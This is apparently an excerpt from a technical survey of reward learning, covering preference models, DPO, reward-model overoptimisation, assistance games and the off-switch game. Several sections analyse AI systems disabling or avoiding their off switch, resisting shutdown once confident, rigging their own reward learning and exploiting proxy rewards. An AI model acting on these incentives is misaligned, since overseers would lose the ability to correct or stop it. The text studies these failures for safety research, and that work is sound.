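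### Any choice as evidence

People reveal preferences in other ways as well. They push a robot's arm aside or run to switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers most of these cases. It needs a set of options C from which the person chose, and a map ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The map is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and can't directly score a push or a button press. The person is then Boltzmann-rational over the options:

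P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

| The person's choice | Options C | Behaviour ψ assigns to each option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on display | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
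| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on as planned |

With these entries, a comparison gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a demonstration gives the maximum entropy model from the previous section.

The off switch shows why the unchosen option matters. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 2. Crossing the rug either doesn't change the reward or reduces it by 3, and the robot considers both equally likely. Carrying on is worth 2 or −1, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, a person would switch the robot off 12% of the time if the rug doesn't matter and 73% of the time if it does. If they switch it off, the robot's probability that the rug matters rises from 50% to 86%. If they watch and do nothing, it falls to 23%.

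This second inference holds only if the person could have intervened. If they had left the room, their inaction would tell the robot nothing. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk: an option set that nobody states explicitly may be wrong, and the inferred reward then suffers. (Wrong models of how people choose are a wider problem, taken up later.)

Because the same formula describes pushes, comparisons and demonstrations, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided the choices are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. The person's decision to use one kind of feedback can itself be evidence, since someone who reaches for the off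 switch has decided against a gentle push.

### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a choice. The designer picked it from all the rewards they could have written, presumably because it worked in the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat such a reward, which they call a proxy, as evidence about the true one. Their model of the designer is

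P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment)

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer never thought about.

Suppose three candidates for the true reward agree on everything except lava, which they score at −10, 0 and +10 per step. The training maps have no lava, so the behaviour that the proxy produces there earns the same return under all three. The proxy therefore gives no evidence for one candidate over another, and if they started out equally likely, they remain so. The robot has learned the designer's preferences about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

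The robot still has to use this uncertainty when it plans. The mean reward for lava is 0, so a robot that plans for the mean, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, will cross the lava whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Here the worst reward for lava is −10, so the robot takes a detour.

Computing the posterior exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. In one of the two approximations, the robot computes how it would behave on the training maps under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

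They tested this on simulated grid maps in which 5% of the test cells were lava, and counted the runs in which the robot entered one. When the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, unlike a robot that took the proxy literally. In another version, lava resembled a target on one sensor and grass on the other, and the robot headed for the target that matched on both sensors. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 noisy measurements per cell and no feature for lava. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

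Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. They suggest having the robot ask its designer about unfamiliar things, which seems a better use of the uncertainty than always assuming the worst.

### Leaving the reward inside the policy

Developers of language models adopted the comparison method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. The state is now a prompt x, and a whole response y takes the place of a clip. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

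expected reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to a response. The penalty, with strength τ, keeps the language model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

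Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the known solution of the problem above, which is again a Boltzmann formula:

π(y | x) = π_original(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It requires a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it in practice. But solving for the reward gives

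r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_original(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The preference probability depends only on the policy, so training can adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices likely.

Suppose τ = 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. Their implicit rewards, leaving out the shared term, are 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and −0.35. The model then predicts the person's choice with a probability of two thirds. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

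Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that this form excludes no useful reward. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each set of such rewards includes one that fits the form. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found that the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. However, it usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, a condition that caused trouble in Pong. An explicit reward may also help in new environments, as a later section discusses.

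### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that maximises it will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

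They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The average gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first is a parabola, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

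The smooth curves are averages, and the scores for single prompts vary erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

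Random error in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 above average in true quality, so more optimisation still helps. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors have to be more systematic. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

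Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Direct preference optimisation also suffers from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods of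 this kind when another language model judges quality.

How far is it safe to optimise, given the amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit by treating the true qualities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that

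gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K should therefore grow only about as fast as log(pM). Beyond that point the data can't support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the proxy. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiment is stronger evidence that growth is slow, since √M explained only 80%.

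Fresh comparisons on the policy's new behaviour should help, as they did in Pong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. These experiments use a gold model in place of people, so they leave out errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

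### Building and testing reward models since 2025

The reward models described so far output only a single number. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Many also use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. Experts wrote the early rubrics by hand, which was too much work at scale. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists newer systems that generate a separate rubric for each prompt, and some that revise the criteria as the policy changes.

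Rubrics are easier to inspect than a bare number, but a policy can still exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports results for a model trained on medical questions with rubric rewards and evaluated on a different, harder medical test. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a scientific task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

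Developers want to spot a bad reward model before training a policy on it. The first widely used test, *RewardBench* (2024), checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills, and in most of them the model must pick one good response out of four. Part of the drop may come from this format, since a random guess is right 25% of the time with four options, compared with 50% with two.

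High accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark do correlate strongly with later performance.

One possible cause of the mismatch is that a generative model can pick the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) compared two scores on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies, while accuracy combined with a check of the stated reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation more likely.

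A reward model that works well for best-of-n sampling can still fail in reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, two of them soon led to worse policies, while the standard Bradley-Terry model did not show the same rapid decline. A test that only ranks existing responses can miss this failure, because reinforcement learning produces new responses that the test did not include.

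Most benchmarks also treat one preference per pair as correct, although people disagree. Pooling their comparisons raises further problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can predict what a particular user prefers. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with their ranking by the policies they produced in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. Even the best of the three only weakly predicts which reward model will produce the best policy.

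## Learning the reward while helping the person who holds it

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a reward from the behaviour of a person who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because a learner also needs to see where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate. And a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. They instead proposed a single game in which the robot aims from the start to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

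### The assistance game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which many later papers call an assistance game, is a Markov game between a person and a robot. It has the usual states, transition function and discount factor, with actions a_H for the person and a_R for the robot. It adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and parameters. The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the true parameter θ.

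The game begins with s₀ and θ drawn at random from P₀. The person sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot doesn't observe it. The person teaches and the robot asks questions when doing so raises the total reward, though the definition requires neither.

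This game is easier to solve than the general team problem in which each player sees only part of the situation, because θ is the only private information. It can be reduced to a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything that both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has one decision-maker and a hidden state. Here the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. An optimal robot can therefore discard the history and keep only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

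With 3 human actions and 10 possible parameters, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) rewrote the Bellman equation for this game, using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Their version keeps the optimal solution, reduces the complexity by an exponential factor and allows for people who act imperfectly.

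The solution is the best pair of policies the two players could agree on in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such an agreement is unrealistic because nobody can program the person.

### Why an expert demonstration can teach badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference between performing and teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

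An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. If θ is 0.49, those staples are worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, plans for the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1, but a robot that expects an expert infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total is about 4.1 higher, even though the person's own items are worth 0.02 less.

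The same sum shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making one of each leads to a total reward of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), so the person should make one of each for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so the expert policy is not the person's best response to a robot that expects it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered the robot for half of the time, and the robot then started from a random cell and acted alone, using a reward it had inferred by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The expert demonstrator went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

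θ·φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature totals along the path, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with immediate reward. In the paper's example, this demonstrator visited every area of high reward.

They compared the two demonstrators on 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features. Teaching led to a better reward estimate and less lost reward, and the differences were far larger than chance would explain (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on all three measures). The robot did best when it expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expected perfection, many rewards predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which was correct. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve, but not whether people teach this way.

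### The off-switch game

Inverse reward design uses a robot's uncertainty to make it avoid unfamiliar terrain. In an assistance game, uncertainty can also give the robot a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

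Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A rational person who knows the value will allow the plan only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. Deferring is better than switching off as long as the person errs in fewer than three cases out of seven.

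The result changes if the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's choice | Plan is good with probability 0.6 | Plan is good with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | **6** | **9.9** |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.9 |

If the person is rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the plan could be either good or bad. With the fallible person, a robot that is more than 89% sure of its plan does better by disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off.

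They also derived the robot's incentive to defer when its belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of getting corrections from someone whose decisions depend on that value. The second is the loss corrections would cause if they came at random. If the person's choices were unrelated to the value, the robot would never do better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

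Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted deferred more but was less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

### When the model is wrong

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn the value of its plan and then decide whether to carry it out. In the example, this would be worth 6 minus whatever the robot lost by finding out, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the fallible person.

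Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a general objection on this point, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask which colour they like, but once it has the answer, it has no reason to let anyone switch it off. It can foresee this, so it already has a reason to resist being switched off before it has asked.

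In replies quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Russell answers that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave zero probability to every better alternative. He says that while real uncertainty remains, the AI will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It will also announce its plan before doing anything that might be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Russell adds that a slightly wrong reward may not matter much. If maximising it gave people 99.9% of what the true reward would, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

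Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can state today to settle on a reward far from what they value. If someone did find the right rule, the AI would do what people want, but people still couldn't correct the AI if they had made a mistake in the code.

The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write a prior and a model of human behaviour that lead the machine close enough to the true reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small mistake can be enough to stop a machine from deferring to the person. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and gives advice. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made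 a sign error, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes that action, whatever the person advises. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the expected reward by 2.5, more than the working machines can make up. Adding an off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine values being off at 0, less than the risky action.

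If the programmer instead hard-codes the machine to obey a shutdown command, the person can advise the safe action and then switch off any machine that ignores the advice. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the state where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working machines shut down. Carey also tried setting the shutdown reward equal to what the machine expects from continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty and failed when it brought a small benefit.

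The theorems about deference don't cover Carey's machine because they assume that the robot's probabilities for θ are correct. A later proof in *Human Control* (2023) explicitly states conditions under which an assistance-game agent never keeps running when a vigilant person would ask it to stop. These include that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Russell is right that uncertainty protects people from a robot that hasn't yet learned what they want, but it protects them much less from mistakes in how the robot learns, which are one of the main reasons to have an off switch.

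There may also be no true reward for the prior to include. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that one exists. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, more observation won't reveal such a function. A later section discusses what can be inferred from an inconsistent person.

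### When the learner can influence its reward

A machine that learns its reward while acting may also influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward a probability once the agent's full history of actions and observations is known. They call the process uninfluenceable if these probabilities are only the agent's estimate of something that the environment has already settled:

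P(reward | history) = Σ P(reward | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about the answer, but not the answer itself. A process is riggable if the reward the agent learns, averaged over possible histories, depends on the agent's policy.

Suppose a child will choose a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because we assume banking is easier. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother because her answer leads to the reward of 10.

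Now suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given a higher reward by either standard, 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when the learning process is unriggable, an optimal agent never chooses an option that is worse under every reward function. For any riggable process, the rewards can be relabelled so that an optimal agent does.

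Even an unriggable process may allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent playing chess is rewarded for a white win or a black win, and the agent then plays the rewarded side. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

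Their remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the default policy was to ask the mother. The table uses her answer as the true reward.

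| Answers the parents would give | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | True reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each independently "banker" or "doctor", with equal chance | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

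In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids learning something it could already predict. Until it asks, its reward remains an even mixture of the two careers, so the money counts for half of 10.

An assistance game avoids rigging in principle, because θ is fixed before the robot acts and the robot only gathers evidence about it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to settle a great deal in advance.

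### From small games to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block gives both players a reward of 1, and each incorrect one gives them −1.

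Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little by making the signal clearer. They warn that this changes the game the assistant and the person are playing and could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by keeping the person from building. Even the best version of PPO built only 7% of the house.

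AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. One neural network takes the history so far and outputs probabilities for the assistant's next action, the person's next action, and the type of block that belongs in each position, along with an estimate of future reward. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and pick an action, and the network then trains on the search's choices and on what happened. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

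Training also required a realistic simulated person. Models that simply maximised reward finished 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results by combining imitation with tree search, which finished 44% in five minutes. They used this simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, as developers often train language models:

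| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. If a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed similar ones. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues judged hard to apply here because single moves are difficult to rate. They suggest training language models in a similar game, with chat messages as actions and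 a hidden task description as θ, but they did not test this.

Researchers in 2026 looked for guarantees in simpler settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that a person and an assistant play over many rounds, and introduces a measure of how much reward the two lose together. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly after seeing one human action, although the general problem remains intractable.

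Their example shows why the robot's assumptions about the person matter. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one before the robot adds another. The person wants either an L or another shape. The L allows the person's block to go on top or at the side, but the other shape requires it at the side. A robot that expects an expert assumes that someone who wants the L chooses the side half of the time. If the robot initially gives the other shape probability b, a block at the side raises that to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 25%, the probability reaches only 40%, so the robot completes the L. A block on top would also lead to an L, so a person who wants the other shape has no way to get it.

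Lazarski and Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person anticipates this response. Someone who wants the L is then better off putting the block on top, because that leaves the robot less uncertain. So if the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the other shape and builds it. This works if people choose their actions with the robot's interpretation in mind. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot responds better to people's actions even when people don't choose them this way, but their evidence comes from a simple block-building task.

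## Why learn a reward instead of copying behaviour

A learner with demonstrations can train a policy without a reward, by using supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. This is called behaviour cloning, and it takes less computation than inverse reinforcement learning because the learner never has to solve a planning problem. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, justified the extra work of learning a reward by calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

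A reward is succinct only if it is simpler than the policy it produces. In a maze of 400 cells, a reward only has to mark the exit, while a policy needs a direction for every cell. A reward is robust only if small mistakes in learning it harm behaviour less than small mistakes in copying would. It is transferable only if the reward that fits the demonstrations is also right in a new environment, which the next section covers. All of this assumes that the task has a reward.

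### Can every goal be a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

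1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the person prefers.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

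The first four are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility u for whole histories. They already give a reward of a kind, since the agent could receive the change in u at every step, but computing that change may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

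where h is the rest of the history. The discount can differ from step to step, so the result covers tasks with and without discounting.

Some reasonable goals violate these conditions. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety margin at or above zero. Plan A earns 2 with a margin of 0, plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1, and plan C earns 0 with a margin of 1. A is better than B because B breaks the safety rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides between A and C, or between B and C. The mixture with A earns 1 on average, the mixture with B earns 1.5, and both meet the safety rule. The mixture with B is therefore better, which violates independence.

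Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. One response is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of separate rewards that singles it out. Bowling and colleagues note that this flexibility requires giving up at least one of the five conditions.

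In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, action and next state, can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another is to take a different action in each of two states. For example, a robot that alternates between two rooms must sweep one and mop the other, but it can choose which one to sweep.

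The robot has four policies, and its return is the sum of its rewards in rooms A and B. The two acceptable policies sweep one room and mop the other, while the two unacceptable ones sweep both rooms or mop both. Taken together, the policies in each pair sweep each room once and mop each room once, so the two pairs have the same combined return under any Markov reward. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

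Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a violation of the fifth condition. The robot's action in A determines whether mopping or sweeping B is better, but no factor γ(t) can reverse a preference. Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state includes the robot's previous action, a reward of 1 for each change of action expresses the task.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient test for whether a matching reward exists in a given environment. However, they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works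 in all of them, which limits how far a reward can transfer.

The limit is less severe for a learner with demonstrations. If the expert always sweeps A and mops B, a reward of 1 for matching the expert's action and 0 otherwise makes that policy optimal. But this reward only restates the policy, no more succinctly, and it gives 0 for mopping A and sweeping B, which the expert would have accepted.

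### How copying errors add up

The usual argument against behaviour cloning is that the cloned policy is not robust. It trains only on states the expert visited, so a mistake may take it to a state where it has no examples to follow, which makes further mistakes likely.

Let e be the probability of a mistake at each step while the learner is still on the expert's path, let T be the number of steps, and let the reward at each step be at most 1. In the worst case, a learner that leaves the path never returns and gets no more reward. A mistake then loses the reward from about T/2 steps on average, and there are T chances to make one, so the total loss is on the order of eT². If the learner can recover at once, each mistake loses the reward from one step, and the total loss is only eT.

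With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT² is 100, the most the learner could have earned, while eT is 1. The exact expected loss without recovery is about 37, less than eT² because the learner can leave the path only once. For T = 10 the loss is 0.53, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about seventy times larger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that the quadratic bound is tight, even in environments with three states.

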